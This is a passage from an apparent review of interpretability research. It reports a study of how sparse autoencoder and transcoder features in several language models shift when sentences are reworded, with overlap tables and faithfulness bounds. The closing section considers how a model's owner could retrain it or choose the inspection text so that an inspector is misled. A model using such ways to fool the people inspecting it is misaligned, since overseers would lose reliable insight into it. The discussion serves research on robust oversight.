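Researchers can also train models to have simpler circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for several simple tasks contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable links between them. However, models with fewer connections are less capable.

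### When a sentence is reworded

Arora and colleagues avoid autoencoders partly because autoencoders introduce errors. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff examined how those errors and the features respond to slight changes in the input. They use the term "interpretable replacement network" for a network that stands in for part of a language model and has features people can label. They tested sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the model's activations, and transcoders, which reproduce how a layer's neurons transform those activations.

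The researchers picked a word in each sentence and recorded the 20 most active features at that word. They then reworded the text before it to three degrees. The minor change replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, the medium change replaced all the content words, and the major change used a language model to rephrase the sentence.

They compared the top-20 lists using the overlap measure that Bareeva and colleagues used for photographs. If the lists share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

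| Model | Replacement network | Minor: worst layer | Minor: average | Major: worst layer | Major: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
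| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, where the overlap fell by 73% and 95%, from 1 to 0.27 and 0.05. An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share about two of their 20 features. The other eight replacement networks kept more, but each still lost most of the overlap in its worst layer after a major change.

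The figures come from a search over possible activations, not from the reworded sentences themselves. For each sentence, the researchers found the lowest and highest value that each activation took across all the rewordings. They then searched everywhere between these limits for the combination of values that changed the features most. If two rewordings give (0, 0) and (1, 1), the search may also use (1, 0), which neither produces. GPT-2 has 768 of these values at each token, so most of the combinations probably correspond to no rewording at all. The overlap for real rewordings is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

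The choice of words also made large changes more likely. In each sentence, Ladner and Althoff picked the word with the most dictionary meanings, such as "culture", which can refer to cells or workplaces. A synonym from a database may not fit the context, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that features may also change because the model itself behaves differently. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor rewordings, so low overlap isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the replacement network. They also point out that high overlap isn't always good, since a network with the same features active for every input would have perfect overlap and explain nothing. A stable but wrong description of the edited adding network has a similar problem.

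They therefore measured faithfulness separately, as the largest difference between any number in the replacement network's output and the number it should reproduce. If the right output is (3, 1) and the replacement gives (2.8, 1.5), the difference is 0.5. A verification program calculated an upper limit on this difference across the searched region. The difference was substantial in all layers of GPT-2 and grew in later ones. A search for inputs that produced large differences found the same trend, so the trend was not just a result of the program overestimating the difference.

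Training GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to reduce this difference lowered the proven limit by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14 and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the list throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model's own sensitivity, which is plausible because the new autoencoder follows the model much more closely.

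These proofs cover one layer at a time. They also start from activations the researchers recorded, so they don't guarantee anything about a rewording that produces activations outside the recorded range.

### Changed inputs and changed models

Bolukbasi and colleagues, like Ladner and Althoff, changed the text but not the language model's weights. Huang and colleagues tested whether labels were accurate, and Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits were faithful, also in unaltered models. These results are evidence about whether an explanation is true and applies to new text, but they don't show whether it would stay the same, or remain correct, after an owner retrained the model to mislead an inspector.

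Robustness to rewording doesn't imply robustness to changes in the model, or the reverse. Even if a neuron responds to Texas in every possible wording, the model's owner could still move that function to a different neuron. Features that change whenever someone rewords a sentence might hardly change when someone retrains the model.

Top-activating examples have the same weakness in text as in images. A neuron can already look quite different from one collection of text to the next, so an owner who knew which collection an inspector would use might not need to change what the neuron does on other text to mislead the inspector.

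None of these studies ran a direct counterpart to the AlexNet experiments, which would retrain a language model to change a neuron's top-activating text without changing the model's predictions. Researchers could then trace the circuit again and check whether its neurons still had the effects their labels suggested.
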